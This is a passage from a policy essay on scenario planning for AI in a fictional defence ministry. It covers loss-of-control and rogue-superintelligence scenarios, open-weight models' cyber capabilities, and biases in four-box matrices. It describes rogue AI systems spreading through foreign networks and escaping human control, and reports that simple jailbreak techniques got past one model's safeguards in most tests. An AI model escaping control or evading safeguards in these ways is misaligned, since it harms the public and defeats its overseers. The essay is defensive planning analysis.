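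The Robot Insurgency exercise shows why it matters which actors scenarios include. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Threatening retaliation might make Beijing stop, but it would have no effect on a rogue AI already running on machines in fifty countries. A ministry whose scenarios include only states would begin the crisis without terrorists or a rogue AI on its list of suspects.

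The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* begins in early 2027 with companies racing to build AGI and goes on to describe a struggle among the AI systems themselves. A story can change its main actors partway through like this, but an axis labelled "which state leads" fixes them at the start.

Planners who wanted an axis for agency could define it without mentioning superintelligence. At one pole, a person approves every important step an AI system takes. At the other, AI agents work for months without approval, spend money and make agreements with other agents. An axis should lie mostly outside the ministry's control, and this one would, because the ministry could set approval rules for its own systems but not for those of other countries and companies.

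### The workshop in Ottawa

Eight published scenario sets use two or more axes, but none uses loss of control as an axis. The clearest exception is the workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted it. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Cass-Beggs and da Mota published the report in 2026.

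They used three variables, each describing the world in 2030.

| Variable | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | Stall; plateau; continued fast progress; AGI; superintelligence |
| Controllability | People can reliably control AI systems; they cannot |
| Number of actors at the frontier | Many; two or a few; one with an unassailable lead |

Multiplying five by two by three gives 30 combinations, too many for a one-day workshop. The organisers used a set of rules to cut them to five scenarios. They favoured extreme futures, arguing that these are harder to deal with and that governments tend to neglect them. They treated a plateau as much the same as fast progress, since nobody living through a plateau could be sure it would last. They skipped AGI because they expected that running many fast copies of a human-level system would soon lead to superintelligence.

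For the less capable systems, they kept only the controllable versions because they thought control was more feasible there and that firms would adopt reliable systems more widely, which would bring more misuse and dependence. They kept controllable superintelligence despite thinking it very unlikely, because some companies and governments are counting on it.

The five scenarios do not fit a grid. They form a tree, in which each question comes up only on the branches where its answer makes a difference:

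- AI remains below AGI in 2030
  - Progress stalls: **AI Stall**
  - Progress continues quickly: **Precarious Precipice**
- Superintelligence exists in 2030
  - People can control it
    - Two or more developers have it: **Hypercompetition**
    - One developer has it: **Hyperpower**
  - People cannot control it: **Rogue ASI** (artificial superintelligence)

On the superintelligence branch, combining two values for control with three for the number of actors would give six boxes. The branch has only three endings, and one of them, Rogue ASI, covers all the uncontrollable boxes. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that one rogue superintelligence and several would have similar consequences, since a fight among several would probably not put people back in charge.

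The discussion groups were divided in the same way. Hypercompetition had one version for private companies and another for two rival states. Hyperpower had one version in which the United States controlled the system and another in which China did. Rogue ASI had no American or Chinese version. The differences between versions mattered a great deal to the participants. Some in the group discussing the Chinese version called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen", and several described the United States as Canada's ally.

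Participants in the Rogue ASI group expected events to move too fast for decision-makers. They considered using electromagnetic pulses to destroy electronics worldwide, but acknowledged that this would cause mass starvation. Their more practical suggestions included networks with no outside connection, stockpiles, systems that work without computers, and training modelled on Cold War plans for surviving a nuclear attack. Their top priority was an international agreement to avoid the scenario. The report adds emergency plans to isolate or destroy the data centre where such a system first appears, and tells governments that in this scenario "the AI is the enemy", not merely a tool an enemy might use.

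The workshop shows that officials can discuss loss of control in a national-security exercise. It is weaker evidence that such an exercise improves decisions, since it lasted one day and the report does not say whether any department changed its plans. The choice of variables also reflects the hosts' mission. The think tank's Global AI Risks Initiative exists to reduce global risks from advanced AI, so the workshop's focal question was broader than a contest between states.

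The organisers' rules for choosing scenarios kept only the controllable versions of less capable AI, which left no separate scenario for a rogue system that people could still defeat. Precarious Precipice does include serious accidents with unreliable agents. But a loss of control caused by AI short of superintelligence, like the cyberattack in RAND's exercise, deserved its own scenario because it is the kind a government can do most about.

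### The ministry's matrix with control as an axis

The invented ministry can try the same change. It keeps the national lead axis, because which country leads affects its allies and suppliers, and replaces the capability pace axis with control. To keep the comparison simple, it assumes fast progress in all four boxes.

| | United States leads | China leads |
|---|---|---|
| People keep control | The best tools are American, and Washington can switch them off. The ministry needs guaranteed access. | Chinese cyberattacks outpace repairs. The ministry needs its own computing capacity and a united alliance. |
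| People lose control | A system built in America spreads through foreign networks. The ministry needs early detection, isolated backups and staff who can work by hand. | A system built in China spreads through foreign networks. The ministry needs early detection, isolated backups and staff who can work by hand. |

The two columns call for different plans in the top row but nearly the same plan in the bottom row. The ministry's choice of procurement option also matters little in the bottom row, because American models, open-weight models in a national data centre and short contracts with several suppliers would all leave its work dependent on AI. The data centre would help only if the ministry could cut it off from outside networks.

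The columns would still matter a little. An American laboratory would probably warn an ally sooner than a Chinese one would, and Beijing might take an accusation badly even if it was true. If people lost control of only some systems, the country with the best remaining ones would have the most help to offer. These differences affect the first hours of the response more than they affect what the ministry has to buy or train for beforehand.

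Crossing control with capability pace makes a better grid. If progress is slow, engineers might need a month to remove a rogue agent from the software that schedules a country's ports; if progress is fast, they might never remove it. Those two futures call for different preparations, so the two cells in the bottom row are no longer the same. But this version leaves out national lead, which may be what the minister asks about most often.

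A tree lets the ministry avoid the choice. The ministry first asks whether people keep control of AI. If they do, it uses its original grid of capability pace and national lead. If not, it uses one additional scenario, with a mild and a severe version. This makes five scenarios, as in Ottawa.

### The case for leaving control off the axes

The ministry's bottom row is a good argument for leaving control off the axes. A grid has only four boxes, and one is wasted when an axis produces the same plan twice. Planners can still deal with control separately, as they would with an earthquake or a pandemic, and can consult specialists who understand AI systems better than most defence officials do.

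Much of the preparation for a rogue AI is also useful in other futures. Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide policies into "no regrets" actions, which help in several scenarios, and "necessary bets", which a government needs mainly for one. The first group includes protecting networks from attack, reporting AI incidents and keeping copies of essential knowledge offline. A ministry that did all of this for ordinary reasons would be partly ready for a rogue AI even if it had never written a scenario about one.

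The argument is right about the grid but does not cover the "necessary bets". For Rogue ASI, these include a way to stop anyone in the world from building superintelligence until there is good evidence that people can control it. A ministry that looks only at capability pace and national lead has no reason to work on that, because no quadrant requires it.

Some policies that help in a race between states could also make loss of control more likely. For example, CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. In a matrix of pace and lead, this policy does well in every future where China is ahead. But if China's developers could not control the system, copying it would create a second system with the same problem. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of one of Mitre's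 talks, reports that he made a similar point about his own list, stressing that reducing one of the five problems could make another worse.

The ministry could catch mistakes like this without making control an axis. Before adopting an option that does well in all four quadrants, it could test that option in a fifth scenario where the AI system does not do what its owner wants.

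## Why spread to non-state actors rarely becomes an axis

Non-state actors here are criminals, terrorists and other small groups that no government runs. Of the eight published scenario sets with two or more axes, only Clingendael's has an axis that even partly covers what AI such groups can get. This gap is easy to miss because planners use the word "diffusion" for four different things.

### Four things called diffusion

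In 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Publishing the weights is open release. The model also brings Z.ai closer to its American competitors, which is catch-up by a rival state. If a factory in Shenzhen builds the model into its machines, that is adoption in an economy. If a ransomware gang downloads it and uses it against a hospital, that is access by non-state actors.

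Brannen's axis for OpenAI measures adoption. Participants in the Capitol meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists also used "diffusion" to mean adoption, when discussing China's "AI Plus" strategy of putting AI into existing industries. Sullivan and Feldman ask about catch-up, and Anthropic's two futures depend on it. Carnegie's frontier premium includes open release, but as a way for a country to manage without American models. Britain has a scenario about open release, called Open Frontier, but no axis for it.

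Scenario matrices usually fold access by non-state actors into an axis about concentration or catch-up. RAND put its scenario The Wild Frontier in the row where several developers race closely, and the Centre for Future Generations plots the concentration of development. But the number of developers doesn't determine how many people can use what they build. One laboratory could publish the world's best model, while ten others could each build a good one and restrict access to it. Catch-up is also a poor substitute, because a gang doesn't have to reproduce a breakthrough that someone else has put online.

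### Why planners leave it out

Some planners treat misuse by small groups as a hazard that belongs in every future. Sullivan and Feldman describe attacks that use AI in World Three, where AI is superintelligent and easy to copy, and misuse in World Five, where it is neither. The Canadian workshop listed such misuse among its risks without making it a variable. But a hazard that is present in every future can still vary a great deal. For example, a gang whose model is three months behind the best poses a different problem for police than one whose model is two years behind.

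Another explanation is that planners expect wide access to follow from decentralised development, and RAND's placement of The Wild Frontier is good evidence for this. That assumption is unsafe, since a single company made GLM-5.3 available to everyone.

Planners might also leave the spread off their axes because they regard it as predetermined, like Wack's flood on its way down the Ganges. People who test models come close to this view. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, reports that the company expected the hacking skills of its Mythos Preview model to reach many other models eventually. But none of the scenario sets gives this as a reason for choosing other axes, so this explanation is a guess.

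There is better evidence that defence institutions sort threats by state. *Red Lines* (2026), a CNAS report, counts at least seven Chinese developers of formidable open-weight systems and presents them as a threat from China. An analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, frames open release as a question of national lead in its title, *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026). Both may be right about China, but once somebody has downloaded a model, its developer's nationality does little to predict who will misuse it.

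*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, shows this habit even though one contributor argues against it. The political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not free any state from the fear of nuclear retaliation. A country planning to destroy a rival's whole arsenal at once could never rehearse the attack, and the rival could respond with decoys or by disconnecting its systems from networks. Because nuclear powers would still deter each other, Fearon thinks the main danger is that AGI would help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction or undermine social cohesion.

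If Fearon is right, a ministry should worry less about which state leads and more about who else has the technology. In the same volume, Karl Mueller replies in effect that leaders may start a war over what they believe AGI can do, even if they are wrong, which would keep a national lead important. The editors summarise Fearon's view fairly, but according to a footnote, "stability" in the collection generally refers to conflict between states. They close with three dilemmas, none of them about small groups: how speed affects stability, how perceived capabilities differ from real ones, and whether states and firms will compete or cooperate.

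### How far open models trail

Whether non-state access deserves an axis depends partly on how soon anyone can download a model close to the best. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on a general index. The lag grows by a day every day until the next open release. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind by 3 December.

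Epoch AI, a research institute, instead averages the lag between open and closed models over time. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open model and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six when they required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher than the closed model's.

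Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), run their own tests. DeepSeek's published results suggested that its V4 Pro model was about two months behind American models, but CAISI included tests that are not public and found a lag of eight months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* both cover GLM-5.2. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI, covers its successor, GLM-5.3.

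| Source | Open model | What the tests cover | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, some tests private | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best on each day | General ability | 4, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
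| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | About 3 |

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Epoch AI thinks developers of open models may tune them more aggressively to public tests. It also notes that closed laboratories don't always release their best models, so the true gap is probably larger than its average estimate. Private tests are the better guide for planning against misuse, because a criminal's target will not be on a public benchmark.

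AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months on cyber through most of 2025, so its figure has since fallen. Barry's later figure, which comes from a different index, does not show a further fall.

### What open models add to misuse

A lag of a few months can still leave a large gap in ability. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* describes the two institutes' July 2026 tests of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model. One test simulated a company network of about 20 machines, with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test on 41 flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so for about half of the flaws.

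Even so, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on a simulated network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. The institutes conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone directs it and gives it initial access. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run bank would be much harder to attack.

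GLM-5.3 is a more serious case. Fasano and colleagues found that it can build complete working attacks by itself, about five months after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, but the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic sells a competing product, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks for six Firefox releases, using security fixes that the developers had published but not yet shipped to users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

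Defenders gain as well. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar. Open models can also help. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions. A critic replies that hospitals can't change their tactics within a week, as a ransomware crew can.

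The evidence cited here on biological misuse consists of expert judgments. Speakers at the Capitol meeting warned that better reasoning could let people without training do work towards biological weapons that now requires experts. Miles Brundage, who contributed to the same collection as Fearon, expects AI to lower the barriers dramatically by 2027. Neither claim comes with a measurement of how much a model would help. A cyber score cannot provide one, because a biological attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. A ministry should plan for the danger because the losses could be enormous, but it should be less confident about the size of the danger than it can be for cyberattacks.

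### What is still uncertain

The ministry's invented list had one entry for non-state actors' access to powerful AI, but it should have had two. One part of this access is a predetermined element. By 2032, criminals will almost certainly have systems at least as capable as the best of 2026, because the weights of models only months behind the best are already public and nobody can recall them.

The uncertain part is how close non-state actors will be to the best systems of 2032, which depends on choices nobody has made yet. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while security partners evaluated the model. A more frightening result might have persuaded the company to wait longer or keep the weights private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against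 it. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, but the debate shows that American policy could change. The White House's voluntary cyber-risk review reportedly covers only closed models so far.

The pace of progress matters too, because the same lag means more when models improve faster. Mozilla compares models by the length of task they can complete and puts open models 4.4 months behind. If the task length of the best closed models doubles every d months and open models are L months behind, the closed models can handle tasks longer by a factor of

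2^(L/d)

Mozilla estimates a lag (L) of 4.4 months and a doubling time (d) of 5.5 months, which gives a factor of 1.74. With the same lag, the factor would be about 2.8 if doubling took three months and 1.3 if it took a year. An access axis therefore depends partly on how fast capabilities grow, so the ministry would benefit from defining it by what small groups can do as well as by the lag in months.

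On this evidence, access to near-frontier AI in 2032 is uncertain enough to be an axis. A planner who is certain the present pattern will continue could reasonably disagree, but would then have to assume wide access in every quadrant, which most published scenario sets do not do.

### A matrix of few or many

The ministry can now use this uncertainty as an axis. At the "many" pole, anyone can download a model no more than six months behind the best closed one. At the "few" pole, the best downloadable model is at least two years behind, and a handful of states and companies keep newer models to themselves. According to the 2026 measurements, the world is at or near the "many" pole.

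The other axis is whether defence or attack has the advantage, which is already a recognised question. Withers's *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a CNAS report, is devoted to its cyber side. The ministry could measure this advantage by checking whether hospitals, ports and power companies repair flaws faster than attackers exploit them.

| | Defence has the advantage | Attack has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
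| Few hold near-frontier AI | A few companies find and fix most serious flaws first. Gangs with old models seldom get through. The ministry has to make sure its country receives the fixes. | A few states and companies can break into almost anything. Criminals cannot, until somebody steals a model. The ministry has to prevent that theft and deter the states. |
| Many hold near-frontier AI | Attacks are constant, but cheap AI tools stop most of them. Damage is concentrated in small towns and clinics that do not update their systems. | Gangs shut down hospitals and ports faster than engineers can restore them. A small group seeking a biological weapon has expert advice. The ministry has to keep services running and control physical materials. |

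The two axes probably affect each other. Restricting access to Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start, so "few" and "defence" may go together. But small defenders benefit from cheap open models, so wide access may also favour defence. All four futures remain plausible, and they need different plans.

Every scenario in the ministry's first matrix was about American or Chinese power. In the top row of this matrix, it still matters a great deal whose companies hold the strongest models. It matters much less in the bottom row, because a port under attack from six gangs has the same problem whether the model they use came from Beijing or Seattle. This matrix has the opposite weakness to the first, since it could leave a ministry unprepared for an alliance dispute or a Chinese military advantage.

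The choice of grid also changes which policies look best. The ranks below are illustrative judgments, with 1 as the most useful. They compare how policies rank across the whole pace-and-lead matrix with how they rank in the two futures where attack has the advantage.

| Policy | Pace and lead | Few, attack ahead | Many, attack ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join American export controls on chips | 1 | 2 | 4 |
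| Protect model weights from theft | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Harden infrastructure against attack | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Screen orders for synthetic DNA | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Export controls and model security come first in three quadrants of the pace-and-lead matrix because both protect an American lead. Hardening would come first in the fourth, where progress is fast and China leads. If spread were an axis, model security would be the top priority in the "few" row, because one stolen file of model weights could give every gang a capability that only a few states had. Once strong weights are public, a thief gains at most a few months' advantage, so backup systems and faster repairs do more good than model security.

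DNA screening also matters more once strong models are widely available. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a sequence is dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. No quadrant of the pace-and-lead matrix gives the ministry a reason to consider screening. In the "many, attack ahead" future, screening ranks second because it applies to a physical step the attacker still has to take, whichever model gave the advice.

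A policy that ranks low within a future can still influence which future arrives. Chinese companies publish the strongest open models, so tighter chip controls might slow their releases. But Raschka found that Amazon's Ergo, the best open model from an American company, was only 177 days behind the leader. Even if every Chinese release had stopped, December 2026 would still have been just inside the "many" pole. The "few" future would require restraint or regulation in the United States as well.

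### Who owns the computers

A serious objection to this grid is that small groups still depend on states and companies for computing power. They cannot train a near-frontier model, so they use what large developers publish or fail to protect. They also need powerful hardware to run the largest models. TechInformed gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of about ten H200s, the data-centre chips on which CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro. If small groups have to rent such machines, governments could require cloud companies to identify customers and watch for attacks. On this view, the non-state threat results from decisions by states and companies, which the usual axes already cover.

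The objection holds for training, and hardware also limits how many copies of a large model a gang could run at once, but the objection is much weaker for a single attack. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3, so at the same compression it would fit on two such chips. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full run on its simulated company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A cloud company would have trouble spotting such a small bill among those of ordinary customers, and it would not see a group that used its own machines. Hardware is also becoming less of an obstacle. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the performance of the best systems within a year.

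Depending on somebody else's chips also doesn't mean being under their control. The ministry could add customer checks at cloud companies to its list of policies, and these would help most against large campaigns. It would still need a scenario in which the attackers run AI on computers in a rented flat, which those checks would not cover.

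## How four equal boxes distort judgment

Whichever axes the ministry chooses, its grid gives all four futures equal space and no probabilities, so the minister can't see from it that one future may be nine times as likely as another. Psychologists have studied how people judge odds when someone else has already divided up the possibilities, and their results suggest that readers will think the four futures are closer to equally likely than they are.

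### Equal boxes suggest equal odds

In 2003 Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked University of Chicago undergraduates about the following week's weather. The median answer was 30% when students were asked how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day, and 15% when they were asked how likely it was that the hottest day would be Sunday. Both questions describe the same event, but the first brings two possibilities to mind, that Sunday will be the hottest day or that it won't, while the second brings seven, one for each day.

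Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in a chapter of *Experimental Business Research Volume III*, attribute the gap to people's starting point. People with little information first split their belief evenly among the possibilities they have in mind (the "ignorance prior"), then adjust too little for what they know. Their probability estimates therefore change with the way possibilities are divided into categories, an error called partition dependence.

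Fox and Rottenstreich found the same effect when people had useful information. Participants read part of a recommendation letter for a job applicant and estimated her chance of an offer. The median estimate was 40% with a yes-or-no wording and 23% with a wording that brought the other applicants to mind. The wording also seemed to affect choices. People could take $10 for certain or choose a gamble that paid $50 if a named company's shares rose more that day than any other company's in a 30-company index. With the yes-or-no wording, 23% chose the gamble, compared with 11% with the other wording.

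In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated most of these experiments with 603 Americans online. The effect on estimates mostly held up but was weaker. Median answers were 24% and 15% for the Sunday question, and 70% and 50% for the job applicant. The effect on gambling disappeared, with 21% and 24% choosing the risky option. Some of the original participants had a chance of winning real money and none of the new ones did, which may have mattered. There is therefore better evidence that the bias would affect the odds the ministry's officials write down than that it would affect what they buy.

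Other experiments come closer to a scenario matrix because the researchers supplied the categories. Fox and Robert Clemen describe five studies in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). In one, they asked members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study this kind of judgment professionally, how many members the society would have in five years. Half saw five ranges with only the top one above 1,000, and the other half saw five ranges with four above 1,000. The median probability of passing 1,000 was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second.

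In another study, business students estimated where two stock indices would close at the end of the year. They rated their knowledge of the American NASDAQ at 7 out of 10 and their knowledge of the Jakarta index at 0. The median answers for Jakarta exactly matched an even split.

A simple model can turn these results into a measure of the bias. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, which looks for ways to reduce partition dependence, treats a stated probability as a mixture of the judge's real support for an event and a prior belief in equal odds. If the event fills k of n categories, b is what the judge would believe without the categories, and w is the pull of the even split, then

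stated probability = w × (k/n) + (1 − w) × b

If two groups have the same underlying belief but different categories, only k/n, their share of the categories, makes their answers differ. Dividing the difference in their answers by the difference in k/n therefore gives w.

| Question | Few categories for the event | Many categories for the event | Implied w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society has more than 1,000 members (experts) | 1 of 5: 12% | 4 of 5: 27% | 0.25 |
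| NASDAQ closes at 4,000 or below (students) | 1 of 4: 25% | 3 of 4: 50% | 0.5 |
| Jakarta index closes at 4,000 or below (students) | 1 of 4: 25% | 3 of 4: 75% | 1 |

These weights are rough because they come from group medians. The ministry's officials know more about AI than the students knew about Jakarta, but nobody has experienced 2032, so a weight between 0.25 and 0.5 is a reasonable guess. With a weight in that range, an official who privately gives slow progress with a Chinese lead a 6% chance would state 11% to 16% after seeing it as one of four boxes.

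The same bias would inflate officials' estimates of the chance of alignment failure if the ministry gave it a box. If an official thinks the chance is 5%, adding alignment failure as a fifth box beside the original four would raise that estimate to between 9% and 13%. Making it one pole of an axis, so that it fills two of the four boxes, would raise the estimate to between 16% and 28%. People who want control on the axes could not fairly cite the resulting alarm as evidence that the danger is large.

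Leaving an outcome out of the grid distorts judgment the other way. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to estimate the probabilities of different reasons a car might fail to start. When some causes were removed from the list and left to the category "all other causes", people raised their estimate for that category by too little and spread the remaining probability over the causes still listed. A ministry whose grid has no place for alignment failure may likewise shift probability from that outcome to American and Chinese leads.

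Mentioning the danger inside a quadrant probably does not fix this. Fox and Clemen asked people to estimate the chance that a school other than Wharton would top a business-school ranking. Naming several rivals within that single category did not raise the estimate, but giving each rival its own category did. So a rogue AI that appears as an incident in a scenario about Chinese power will tend to get less weight than one with its own box, even when the facts are the same.

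None of these participants used a scenario matrix, and all of them had to state a number or place a bet, which planners in Shell's tradition avoid. But a ministry that never writes down a probability still has to divide its budget. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe a survey of university employees by Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler. When offered a share fund and a bond fund, the employees put an average of 54% of their retirement savings in shares. When offered a share fund and a fund that was half shares and half bonds, they put 46% in the share fund, so 73% of their money went into shares. They were spreading their money across the options on the form, and a ministry could do the same with four quadrants.

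### Vivid stories raise the odds

Each box also contains a story, and imagining a story in detail makes it seem more likely. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) by having political experts work through scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. Econlib (2006) recounts that the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% beforehand, but afterwards the average expert gave Canada's possible futures a combined chance of 158%. The exercise also raised estimates for events that did not happen.

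Tetlock's explanation is that each step of a vivid story, such as Quebec seceding and Alberta then flirting with the United States, makes it harder to keep the other possibilities in mind. According to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, the effect was larger for specialists than for well-informed outsiders, for stories of change than for the status quo, and for stories with more detail. It was also larger for the people Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and criticise their own views, than for hedgehogs, who reason from one big theory, even though foxes are usually the better forecasters. A facilitator who fills a workshop with curious specialists may therefore be choosing the people most susceptible to the effect.

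According to LeCompte, there is limited evidence that scenarios made forecasts less accurate, so the inconsistency is better established than the loss of accuracy. Scaling the numbers back to 100% is not enough to correct them. Suppose the ministry's officials start with 56%, 24%, 14% and 6% for their four futures and, after reading the stories, say 70%, 44%, 24% and 20%, which adds up to 158%. Dividing everything by 1.58 gives 44%, 28%, 15% and 13%. The least likely future, which had the most dramatic story about drones and factory robots, has still more than doubled, from 6% to 13%.

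Training can make scenario thinking useful. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to 45 minutes of scenario training, 45 minutes of probability training, or no training. On the 85 questions about world events scored in the tournament's first year, forecasters with scenario training were more accurate than those with none, and forecasters with probability training were more accurate still.

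The differences were modest. Among people working alone, the average error in a question's first week was 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). In the middle two weeks, the average error was 0.40 both without training and with scenario training, and 0.36 with probability training.

Unlike an ordinary workshop, this scenario training taught people to imagine more futures while also warning them against the mistakes Tetlock had found, overpredicting change and assigning probabilities that add up to more than 100%. The questions stayed open for only about three months on average, so the experiment cannot show that the method works for questions about 2032. It does suggest that a ministry can teach its officials to use scenarios without believing all of them.

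### Equal boxes hide unequal stakes

Even officials with perfectly calibrated beliefs would need to apply them to the grid, because a decision depends on how likely each future is and how much would be lost in it. Suppose the ministry gives fast progress a probability of 0.8 and an American lead 0.7, and treats the two as independent. (If they are linked, the quadrant probabilities change.) A plan that averts a loss of 100 in one quadrant is worth 100 times that quadrant's probability.

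| Future | Probability | Value of averting a loss of 100 | Value if all four were equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, United States leads | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 56 | 25 |
| Fast, China leads | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 24 | 25 |
| Slow, United States leads | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 14 | 25 |
| Slow, China leads | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 6 | 25 |

A stockpile of drone parts made outside China might cost 10 and avert a loss of 100 if progress is slow and China leads, but do nothing in the other three futures. It is worth buying only if the chance of that future is above 10%, the cost divided by the loss averted. If the ministry treats all four futures as equally likely, the chance is 25% and the expected benefit is 25, so it buys the stockpile. By the ministry's own estimate the chance is 6%, which makes the expected benefit only 6, and the money is better spent elsewhere. Partition dependence alone could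 push an official's stated estimate above 10%, since even at the weight found among experts it turned a belief of 6% into a stated 11%.

Equal odds can also make the ministry reject something it needs. An agreement with Washington to guarantee access to American models might cost 40 and, if progress is fast and the United States leads, avert a loss of 100. Its expected benefit is 56, but equal odds reduce that estimate to 25, which is less than the cost.

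Weighting the boxes by the probabilities above also changes the ministry's choice between its three procurement options. Depending on American models overtakes short contracts, with an average rank of 4.6 against 6.5, while a national data centre averages 7.4. This is more a reason to distrust the ranking procedure than to depend on American models, because ranks do not measure how bad an outcome is. Depending on American models ranks twelfth if progress is fast and China leads, but that rank might mean a slow software update or a lost war.

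Some of the largest losses may have no box of their own. Suppose fast progress brings a 5% chance of losing control of an AI system, which would cause a loss of 1,000. With an 80% chance of fast progress, this risk adds 0.8 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 40 to the ministry's expected loss. If a Chinese lead caused a loss of 100 whether progress were fast or slow, a 30% chance of one would add only 30.

A measure that costs 10 and halves the chance of losing control would save 20. It would still be worth buying if the chance were 3%, but not if it were 2%. Nobody knows the true figure that precisely. A ministry with a loss-of-control scenario would at least have to debate whether the chance is above or below the break-even point of 2.5%, a question the pace-and-lead grid leaves out.

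### Lost middles and expiring poles

The usual advice to choose extreme poles leaves the most ordinary futures out of the matrix. At the ministry's fast pole, AI systems do most AI research by 2029, and at its slow pole, progress levels off in 2028. No quadrant describes a future in which AI keeps improving at about the present rate.

The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), a guide for European decision-makers, describes three projections for the next 36 months that differ only in how fast AI improves, and gives each a probability. A matrix of four equal boxes can leave out such probabilities.

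| Projection | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 5% | Small improvements, with most change coming from wider use of existing systems |
| Continued Pace | 50% | Steady gains, and AI agents that handle tasks of several steps with moderate supervision |
| Accelerated Pace | 45% | Gains that build on each other, with AI contributing to AI research |

A planner who drew this as an axis with two extreme poles would keep Plateau and Accelerated Pace and drop the projection the institute considers most likely. The grid would then leave out half the probability and give half its space to a future with a 5% chance. A team could cover every future by dividing the axis in the middle instead, but its writers would still have to set each story at some point along it, and they will usually pick one near the end because it makes a clearer contrast.

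Poles can also go out of date. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. A planner at that time might have defined slow progress as AI still being unable to do a full day's software work by the end of 2027. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks. The slow pole, and the two scenarios that depended on it, would have been out of date more than a year before the planner's deadline.

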